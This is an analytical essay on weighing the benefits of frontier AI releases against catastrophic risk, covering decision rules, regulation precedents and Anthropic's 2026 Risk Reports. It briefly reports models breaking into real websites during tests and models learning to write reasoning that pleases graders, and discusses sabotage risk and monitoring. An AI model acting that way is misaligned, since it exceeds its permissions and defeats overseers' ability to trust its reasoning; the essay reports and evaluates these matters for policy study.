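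Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. In the version with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, it cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same. If AI halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

These percentages apply to a technology that transforms the whole economy, so they aren't limits for an ordinary release. A benefit of $100 a year is about 0.25% of average American consumption. But longer lives would also raise the break-even probability for a single model. At a yearly chance of 1 in 13,000, the catastrophe kills 770 people a year on average. If the model also prevented 770 deaths a year, fewer than one per 100,000 users, its benefits would double and the break-even probability would rise to 1 in 6,500.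 A developer would need evidence that the model prevents those deaths, and a survey of what users would pay doesn't provide it.

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people disagree. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild, should accept less risk than the table shows.

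### Waiting when nobody can undo a release

Jones's cutoffs come from comparing using AI with never using it, but a developer can also wait. Waiting can have *option value*, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the 1 in 20,000 chance is an average. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the model is dangerous and adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and otherwise it adds none. Suppose also that a year of study would show whether the model is dangerous.

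| Decision | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to recall it | $3.5bn | $3.5bn | $7bn |
| Wait a year, then release only if it is harmless | $0 | $9bn | $9bn |
| Release now, and withdraw it after a year if it is dangerous | $3.5bn | $9bn | $12.5bn |

Releasing the model now has a positive net benefit, but if nobody can withdraw it later, waiting is worth $2 billion more. Waiting avoids the second year of risk in the one case in ten where the model is dangerous. If the developer can withdraw the model, releasing now is best, because the developer can act on the same knowledge without losing the first year's benefits.

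The study must also catch enough dangerous models to justify waiting. If it raises no false alarms, it has to catch about 64% of them for waiting to be better than an irreversible release. If it catches none, waiting loses $3.5 billion with no benefit.

Delay costs users $10 billion in the first year, or $100 each for most of them. But if the model would also have prevented 770 deaths, those deaths can't be undone either. Counting them doubles the yearly benefit, so an irreversible release yields $27 billion over two years, compared with $18 billion for waiting. Pindyck notes a similar conflict in climate policy, where emissions stay in the air for a very long time but nobody can recover money spent on unnecessary insulation.

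Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy that adopts a new technology sector by sector. If the technology turns out to be harmful, some sectors won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so society should adopt slowly at first and faster later. In their example, people initially put the chance of a disaster at 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, their estimate falls to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster.

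Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, which helps explain the surprising second figure. Otherwise, a better technology would seem worth adopting sooner. Their model includes no aversion to risk as such, so the case for caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning. Private firms adopt too fast because they ignore part of the harm to others.

Those 40 to 60 years depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology, which fits AI poorly. If people discover most harms through use, they learn less when they hold a system back. That favours faster adoption when they can reverse it. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption might help people learn, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

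Newer models include things a developer can do while it waits. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates the effects of moving a company's computing power from customers to safety research. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of rapid AI progress. The chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but they allow a comparison between the reduction in risk and what customers give up.

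Rivals can make waiting less valuable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares a 24-month pause that both sides keep with a pause by the leader alone. The joint pause leaves a catastrophe probability of 6.7% or 26.1%, depending on how quickly AI would otherwise advance. If the leader pauses alone, its follower overtakes it after about 12 months, and the probabilities are 29% and 49%. A developer that claims a benefit from waiting should therefore say what it expects its competitors to do.

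### Limits on tolerable risk

A fixed limit on risk, like the ones for British nuclear plants, spares a regulator from weighing benefits case by case. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the same two figures for the public, treating a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. In 1986 the US nuclear regulator set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death.

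The model easily meets these standards. If everyone on Earth is equally likely to be among the 10 million dead, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 16 million. A limit on individual risk doesn't distinguish between a small chance of one catastrophe that kills 10 million people and separate accidents with the same expected number of deaths.

Some regulators therefore add a limit on *societal risk*, the chance that many people die at once. The British guidance treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Read literally, the guidance would allow a 1 in 20,000 chance of 10 million deaths, but it was meant for industrial sites. If the limit fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, it would be 1 in a billion for this catastrophe. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites is stricter and requires an accident with ten times as many deaths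 to be 100 times less likely. Extended to 10 million deaths, it would allow a chance of only 1 in 100 quadrillion.

A release just above the 1 in a billion limit would have expected harm of $130,000 a year and benefits 77,000 times as large. Blocking it would be hard to defend if the probability were reliable. A better defence of strict limits is that developers can underestimate risks and exaggerate benefits, and a limit on risk alone keeps the exaggerated benefits out of the decision. But the developer then needs an upper bound on the risk, and a bound of 1 in a billion isn't credible because the analysis could be mistaken.

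In Britain, an operator whose risk is below the intolerable level but above the broadly acceptable one must still reduce it until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*. In 1949, a court explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner killed by a fall of earth, that an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. British nuclear inspectors later suggested that the cost could reach twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times the benefit for high ones, before it became grossly disproportionate.

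This duty can change which version of a model a developer should release. If the running example's risk is only 1 in a million, maximising expected value means leaving out the stronger safeguards, which cost users $1 billion a year and prevent $117 million of expected harm. Their cost is 8.5 times their benefit, so a regulator that used a factor of ten because so many people could die would still require them. British law counts the operator's money, time and trouble as costs, so counting users' lost benefits would extend the rule.

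In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to choose which model abilities should trigger safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on those abilities, because risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define levels of severe risk that they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, but they didn't set a common numerical limit.

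The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a monthly ceiling on total risk, according to Gan. This has an advantage over a limit for each model, because ten models that each just meet such a limit can together pose ten times as much risk. But somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among companies, and a fair division would probably depend on what each model is good for, which would bring benefits back into the decision.

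### Avoiding the worst case

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Unlike the rules so far, it doesn't require even a rough probability. The worst result of releasing the model is 10 million deaths and the worst result of withholding it is that users lose $100 each, so maximin rules out the release whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20 or 1 in 10^20.

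Cass Sunstein, who defended break-even analysis, considers this a terrible rule for most regulation. In *Maximin* (2020) he describes four situations in which it can still make sense:

- The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst case is unlikely, but so bad that preventing it is worth the cost on average.
- The distribution has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

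Expected value already recommends prevention in the first two situations, so maximin changes the decision only in the others. Even there, Sunstein warns against using it when prevention is very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. He adds that a new technology may offer "miracles", whose probabilities are as hard to assign as those of disasters. Frontier AI may have a fat tail and poorly known probabilities, but it might also produce such gains. The conditions therefore support maximin more clearly for cheap safeguards than for a ban.

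A stronger objection is that doing nothing can have a catastrophic worst case too. Suppose a natural pandemic might kill 15 million people without the model, and the model would help scientists stop it. Withholding the model then has the worse worst case, so maximin recommends releasing it, again whatever the probabilities. Versions of the *precautionary principle* that forbid any action that might cause serious harm have the same problem. Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they forbid every option, including inaction.

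The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the idea in 2006 by limiting it to realistic outcomes and to cases where people care little about gains above a safe minimum. That excludes far-fetched outcomes, but an engineered epidemic and a natural one are both realistic. An analyst still needs at least rough probabilities to say which of them the release affects more.

Worst-case reasoning works better for a regulator that doesn't know what a company knows or wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a company that learns about a technology by expanding its use and by waiting. The regulator has its own estimate of whether the technology is harmful, but the company may know more and care less about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guarantee by capping how far the company can expand at each date and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives.

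The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself. A company can't go faster than the cap. If it chooses to go slower, it probably knows something worrying, and its caution helps everyone else too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the cap later, which isn't true of the other rules with an equally good guarantee. But even with this use of the worst case, the regulator still has to estimate the probability that the technology is harmful to calculate the cap.

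### Whether small gains can outweigh deaths at all

Under expected value, enough small gains can outweigh any number of deaths. At $13 million per death, gains of $100 each to 130,000 users offset one death. Some philosophers think small gains and deaths should not be compared this way.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers could free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that they must do so no matter how many people are watching. He compares people one at a time, and no single viewer has as strong a complaint as the technician.

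Comparing people only one at a time seems too strict when the smaller losses are still serious, because it gives no obvious reason to save a million people from paralysis rather than save one life. In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a middle position. Smaller losses can add up to outweigh a death only if each is serious enough compared with death. His test is whether a person could permissibly avoid that loss themselves instead of saving a stranger's life. A person may save their own leg, for example, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. No number of headaches can, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

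A gain of $100 would fail Voorhoeve's test. If every benefit of the model were that small and someone were certain to die because of it, the benefits could not justify the death, however many users there were. But the developer's choice involves a small chance of deaths, and people accept such chances all the time.

In 1997, Alastair Norcross used speed limits to make this reply. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and a lower limit would save some of them at the cost of a few minutes per trip. Most people don't think society must keep lowering the limit until doing so saves no more lives. If small conveniences could never outweigh deaths, it would be hard to justify driving to a restaurant.

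One answer is to judge a risky practice by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. A driver accepts a tiny risk in return for years of convenience, and can justify the practice to every other driver. Voorhoeve and the economist Marc Fleurbaey object that if a policy is certain to kill someone, not knowing who it will be shouldn't make the death easier to justify.

The AI release is easier to defend than driving if certainty of death is what matters, because road deaths are certain to happen every year, while the model has a 99.995% chance of causing no catastrophe in a given year. But the model's benefits may be less widely shared. Nearly everyone who bears the risks of roads also benefits from them, including pedestrians who need ambulances and deliveries. With a yearly risk of 1 in 16 million and a life valued at $13 million, the model imposes a cost of about 81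 cents on each person. Its users get $100 in return, and the other 7.9 billion people may get nothing.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. To meet that standard, a developer would have to show that people who never use the model also gain from it, for example through cheaper medicines or better protection against disease. Paying these people could also help, since users gain enough to cover 81 cents for everyone else.

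How benefits are distributed matters even if nobody pays compensation. An average benefit of $100 could mean $100 for everyone, or almost nothing for most users and a life-saving diagnosis for a few. The survey of American AI users suggests an uneven distribution, since a small minority accounted for much of the total value. Under Voorhoeve's rule, life-saving diagnoses could be weighed against deaths but not small conveniences, so a developer would have to report how many people gain a great deal as well as the total benefit.

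## How frontier developers weigh benefits against risks

Frontier developers mostly set a limit on risk, requiring safeguards of a certain strength before they release a model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic does this too, but since February 2026 it has also promised to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risk that remains. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and each one must include a "risk-benefit determination". Version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, kept the requirement.

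### What Anthropic has promised to explain

A single sentence requires Anthropic to explain whether it believes that the benefits justify the identified risks, and if so why. It doesn't commit the company to stop if the answer is no. It also doesn't specify what to compare the models with, whose gains and losses count, how far ahead to look or how sure to be.

The policy deals only with catastrophic risks, so the comparison leaves out harms such as wrong medical answers and lost jobs. The determination also covers everything the company runs on a given date, rather than one launch. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. It doesn't have to explain why the benefits justified the release until the next report, which may come months after the model goes on sale.

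The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors.

Anthropic set stricter rules for itself when it argues from marginal risk. Suppose it finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway. It must then do the following:

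- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- describe any benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Nobody is assigned to decide what counts as a major role, so the executives who make the argument would presumably decide.

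### The February 2026 determination

In the first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks from sabotage by its own models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new types of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic gave its determination in two sentences near the end of the report. It believed that the risks were low, with a caveat about the pace of AI development, and that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

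Anthropic described three kinds of benefit. It can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as biology research, develop safety practices cheap enough for rivals to copy and for lawmakers to require, and tell governments and the public what frontier models can do. Its examples include discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits and more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days, but it gave no estimate of how much anyone benefited.

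The list leaves out most of the value that ordinary users get from Claude, because Anthropic wanted to count only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry. That is right for a marginal comparison, and more modest than counting every hour Claude saves. But the comparison is the wrong one for judging a release, because it is with a world in which Anthropic is no longer a frontier company. Suppose everything the company does is worth $20 billion a year to society, including one model with a net cost of $2 billion. The company passes its test, even though society would be $2 billion better off without that model. A developer's usual alternatives are to release a model three months later or with stronger safeguards, and it would seldom lose its place at the frontier by doing either.

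Calling a risk "low" doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh it either. In the invented case where the release breaks even at a yearly chance of 1 in 13,000, a chance of 1 in 100,000 passes and a chance of 1 in 10,000 fails, though many people would call both low.

The caveat about pace may matter more than anything else in the determination. Anthropic acknowledged that it could be helping other developers build powerful AI sooner. They can train their own models on Claude's answers, work out how Anthropic achieved its results, or raise money more easily because Anthropic has shown that the business is profitable. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and for governments to adapt. But Anthropic also gave reasons why faster progress might reduce risk, such as by preserving the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. It didn't decide between these arguments and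 said the overall effect could be good or bad.

That position is honest, but it is hard to reconcile with the verdict. If one company's presence speeds up all frontier AI by a few months, the risks and benefits of every rival's systems also arrive sooner. That effect could easily outweigh discounts for nonprofits, so a developer that doesn't know whether the acceleration is good or bad can't be confident about whether the total benefits outweigh the risks.

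Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic did weigh a specific benefit against a specific risk. It had not extended its strictest filters to every use that might help someone design a new biological weapon, because doing so could hold back useful research in the life sciences. The company wasn't sure that any way of getting this risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test. This is a much better question than whether Anthropic should exist, since a company can study both the research that a filter blocks and the misuse that it stops, but Anthropic published no estimate of either. It later put strict biology filters on Claude Fable 5 in June and, according to The Next Web, loosened the safeguards on a public model at some point in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether either change was an improvement.

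### August 2026: more risk and the same verdict

Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that its own models act against what people intend, from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Its models had broken into real websites three times during tests, and nobody noticed until a later review. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but it had become less certain of them and raised the rating as a precaution. The two accounts could both be right if the incidents made Anthropic less certain.

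The gap in Anthropic's biological filters, disclosed in the same report, affected contractors who rate its models' answers. Over eleven months, about 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without the filters because the system had labelled their traffic as internal use. Paid raters are unlikely to be terrorists, and the company was more worried that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. That worry was justified, because a test of how often a filter stops an attack doesn't cover conversations that never reach the filter. The filters may therefore stop a smaller share of misusers than the test result suggests.

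Another disclosure weakens the evidence on misalignment. Developers read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something it shouldn't. If that reasoning affects the model's score during training, the model can learn to write what graders like. Anthropic found that reasoning had accidentally affected the score in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5. It had previously believed it had eliminated almost all such cases.

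Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic still considered its work to pass the cost-benefit test. In February, the company had written that it might have to rely more on the discussion of benefits if risks rose. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August list of benefits includes the delayed release of Mythos Preview, refusals to allow some military and surveillance uses, support for safety laws such as SB 53, and the publication of risk information. He credits the company for several of these but thinks they fall far short of what people had hoped for. Most of them are also ways of reducing risk, and a developer that has already lowered its risk rating because of its safeguards can't count the same safeguards again as a benefit.

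The report also covered an internal system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not plan to release. Keeping it inside the company removes the risk that customers misuse it, but the model can still be stolen, and it can still sabotage the company's research or speed up the development of its successors. People outside the company get no direct benefit from it, so a determination that covers Model 2 has to rest entirely on the value of what Anthropic does with it.

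On new biological weapons, the August report contains something that February's two sentences lacked, which is a set of probabilities. As Mowshowitz summarises them, Anthropic put the chance that a given group makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses or accidentally releases it at 5% to 20% per decade. The overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends match the product of the three steps if there are about ten such groups:

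lowest: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 10 = 1 in 20,000

highest: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 in 50

Mowshowitz considers the first and last steps too low, given how many states have had weapons programmes and how often laboratories have accidents.

Anthropic remarked that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies tens of trillions for the event itself. Assuming $20 trillion for that event and ten times as much for the worse pandemic, these figures put the expected harm at roughly $1 billion to $400 billion a year. If one model raised the chance of such a pandemic by a tenth, it would add between $100 million and $40 billion a year. A model worth $10 billion a year to its users would do far more good than harm at the low end of that range, but far more harm than good at the high end. The range is too wide to settle the question,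 but it shows much more clearly than the word "low" what a reader would have to believe to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk assessments several times in 2026. In March, METR (2026) examined an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic sent it a revised version during the review. In May, METR (2026) found that the February section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said the case rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees because the models had reached the top of most automated tests. Such a survey is thin evidence, since programmers in METR's own trial misjudged how AI had affected their speed.

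Reviewers' terms of access have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal August report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Under the full external review described in Anthropic's policy, a reviewer would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely.

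METR had far more access for its next assessment, including data on training runs and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed about a warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

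Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, AI capabilities must improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so models that normally become nine times better by some measure each year would have to become 81 times better.

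*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's central estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, although an interval that starts at 1.3 leaves room for disagreement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing AI twice as fast as a year ago, but METR's judgment covered only the models' performance on well-specified tasks.

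*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August report with the private version. The public report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it omitted the uncertainty, which mattered more than the guess to readers deciding whether the company was near its threshold.

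METR could publish its conclusions but little of the evidence for them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason, since helping rivals is the effect that Anthropic couldn't resolve in February. But a company would also want to withhold such material for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the material.

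If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to arrange an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions. It has also promised stronger protection against theft, monitoring of all critical AI development work and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. It would have to delay further work only in special circumstances, such as when it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it.

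METR's reviews cover sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not benefits. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether the analysis is sound, how to reduce the risks and whether the redactions are reasonable. Reviewers may dispute any key claim, so they could challenge the risk-benefit determination, but nobody is assigned to do so. METR's expertise is in evaluating dangerous abilities, and checking the benefits would require different experts, such as economists who study productivity or doctors who run clinical trials. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review since April 2026, but had not done so by August.

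### The other developers' frameworks

The other large developers set conditions on risk and have no equivalent of Anthropic's determination in the published versions compared here.

| Framework | Condition for release | How rivals' models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Executives approve the risk assessment and explain whether benefits justify the risks | They can support a decision to go ahead, with approval by the board and the Trust if they play a major role |
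| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | They can justify weaker safeguards, under certain conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A company body finds the safety case adequate | Some safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model doesn't bring a catastrophic scenario significantly closer | Help that is already available elsewhere doesn't count |

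OpenAI's framework distinguishes High abilities, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous, from Critical abilities, which could create new ones. A model with High abilities needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical abilities also needs them during development. Under a framework like this, the case for releasing a model has to depend on its safeguards, since models at the same level would face the same test however useful they were.

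If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. This is narrower than Anthropic's version of the marginal argument, which can rest on what competitors would probably do as well as what they have already done.

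Google DeepMind sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, and writes a safety case before making such a model generally available. It thinks some of its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. Under its own framework, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that gives no more help than existing tools would not trigger this rule. In the framework, Meta describes benefits to society as its reason for building advanced AI, but it doesn't provide a method for weighing them against risks.

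### The marginal-risk argument, premise by premise

Before 2026, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep the absolute risk of its models acceptable whatever rivals did. It dropped that promise because it thought that a lone pause might make the world less safe. The argument needs five premises:

1. Society's risk depends on all frontier developers together.
2. If a careful developer stopped, others would soon build equally capable models.
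3. The others would protect their models less well.
4. While it stays at the frontier, the careful developer makes other companies' models safer through its research, example and advice to governments.
5. It doesn't speed the others up enough to cancel that gain.

The first is hard to dispute, but it offers less justification to the leading developer. If only one company has a model with a certain dangerous ability, all of the risk from that ability is marginal risk.

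The second premise depends partly on timing. Even if a rival would build the ability within a year, holding back leaves a year without it, and governments or researchers might use that time well. The third premise is plausible for some competitors, though the August disclosures make it harder for Anthropic to assume. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's chain of mistakes makes OpenAI's failures look less extraordinary.

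Anthropic has some evidence for the fourth premise. It published methods for training and auditing models that other researchers now use, and it backed SB 53, which passed. No one knows how much risk this removed, and universities or a company slightly behind the frontier could have done some of the work. Anthropic left the fifth premise open in February.

A small example shows how much depends on the last two. Suppose the other developers together pose a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the careful developer adds 0.05 percentage points. If its influence cuts the others' risk by a tenth, or 0.1 points, staying at the frontier reduces total risk only if the acceleration it causes adds less than 0.05 points. If its influence cuts the others' risk by a fiftieth, staying raises total risk even with no acceleration. Benefits to users could still justify staying, but the developer would need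 to show how large they are.

### Objections and replies

Every developer can make this argument. If four companies each pose a 0.1-point risk, each can truthfully say that the other three will leave a risk of 0.3 points whatever it does. If all four go ahead for that reason, they pose a combined risk of 0.4 points, even though each might have preferred that all four stop.

Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem and has made two conditional promises in response. If it has a highly capable model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon have such a model also have strong safety measures, it will match those measures or delay. But Anthropic expects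 that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition holds. Uncertainty about competitors therefore favours going ahead, which reverses the burden of proof that Anthropic's rules seem to set up.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had defended the general position in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that the world would pause if the decision were his alone, but he was unsure whether a partial pause would help. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast. Brinsa recounts that by September Amodei was calling on the industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible because a joint slowdown doesn't leave careless rivals in front. A company that believes the marginal argument should strongly want an agreement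 to slow down together, and its efforts to get one are a reasonable test of whether it is sincere. Anthropic's rules for marginal arguments require it to report those efforts.

Critics also object that the developer itself judges whether its systems' benefits outweigh their risks. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic can be objective about whether its own existence is worthwhile, though he sees both sides of the question. Anthropic partly concedes the objection, and its policy recommends that third parties, probably under government authority, eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until then, it relies on voluntary review and on sharing the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees who can raise concerns. These employees know more than outsiders, but many of them stand to gain from the company's success.

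Commercial interest makes a developer's judgment of its own benefits and risks less reliable, because what supposedly benefits the public also serves the business. Anthropic argues that it does good by staying at the frontier, which is also how it makes money. Such an argument is persuasive only if the company sometimes gives something up because of it. Anthropic has written that there are limits to what it would do to keep its position, and it held back Mythos Preview and Model 2, which is some evidence of restraint. The evidence is weaker for Model 2, because Anthropic still uses the model for its own research, and Mowshowitz suggests that the company may have built it mainly for that purpose or may not want to help competitors.

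Changes to thresholds raise a similar doubt. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in April and July. The July change clarified that a constant rate of progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The company had a decent reason for this, since it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen a threshold, but thinks they should need much stronger grounds when a model is about to cross it.

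### A checklist for reading a determination

- **Decision.** Find the exact choice that the developer is defending. A case for the company's existence doesn't support a particular release.
- **Alternative.** Look for a comparison with releasing later or with stronger safeguards, as well as with not releasing at all.
- **Baseline.** If the developer counts only the risk it adds to what rivals already pose, it should count only the benefits that rivals don't already provide.
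- **Amounts.** Ask for ranges. If the developer can't estimate the chance of catastrophe, it can still publish the break-even probability and explain why it thinks the real one is lower.
- **Double counting.** Safeguards that have already lowered the risk rating shouldn't appear again among the benefits.
- **Effect on rivals.** If the developer doesn't know whether it makes the whole industry safer or more dangerous, its confidence in the total should fall accordingly.
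- **Working safeguards.** Check whether the protections were actually running, and for which users.
- **Review.** Find out who examined the benefits, what they were allowed to see and who could stop them from publishing.
- **A possible no.** Look for a finding that would have led the developer to decide against release, preferably one that it wrote down before it had the results.

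## Releasing in stages to gather the missing evidence

A developer that can't show a net benefit before launch may be able to show one through a *staged release*, which starts with a small or restricted group and widens access as evidence comes in. The case for each new stage can then rest on what happened in the previous stage as well as on forecasts and laboratory trials.

### How a staged release works

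The developer chooses a first group of users that is small enough to limit the harm but similar enough to later users for the results to carry over. Before anyone gets access, the developer writes down what it will measure, which results would justify widening access and which would end the release. It also keeps the ability to withdraw the product. In the earlier example of option value, that ability made immediate release better than waiting.

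The developer should commit to its measures before seeing the results, because otherwise it can pick the flattering ones. Suppose a team tests a useless product on five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is 23%.

The rule of three can help decide how fast to widen access. If 3,000 people use a product and none suffers serious harm, the risk could still be as high as 0.1% per person. At that rate, expanding to 30,000 people would seriously harm about 30. The figure is the same for any tenfold expansion after a stage of n people with no serious harm, because 3/n × 10n is always 30. A threefold expansion would seriously harm at most about nine.

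A first stage can also be an experiment. If more people want access than can have it, the developer can choose them by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. Suppose a model is worth $100 a year to each user, or about $8.33 a month, and the value of people's work varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of $200 a month. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the developer needs about

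2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (200 ÷ 8.33)² ≈ 9,000 people in each group

Few trials before launch include 9,000 people, but a popular product could easily have that many early users. Detecting a gain of $1 a month would take about 630,000 people in each group, which is still possible for a product with 100 million users.

### What driverless cars have shown about injuries and deaths

Testimony from RAND (2018) recommended this approach for driverless cars, with regulators allowing wider use as the cars met stricter safety criteria. Two RAND researchers had already calculated why test driving alone wouldn't be enough. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover

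3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars reduced deaths by 20%, the fleet would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years, for an 80% chance of showing that they were better than human drivers. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to match the human rate of reported injuries.

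Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, has since covered a similar distance by running a commercial service. Its own analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five areas through June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it published.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
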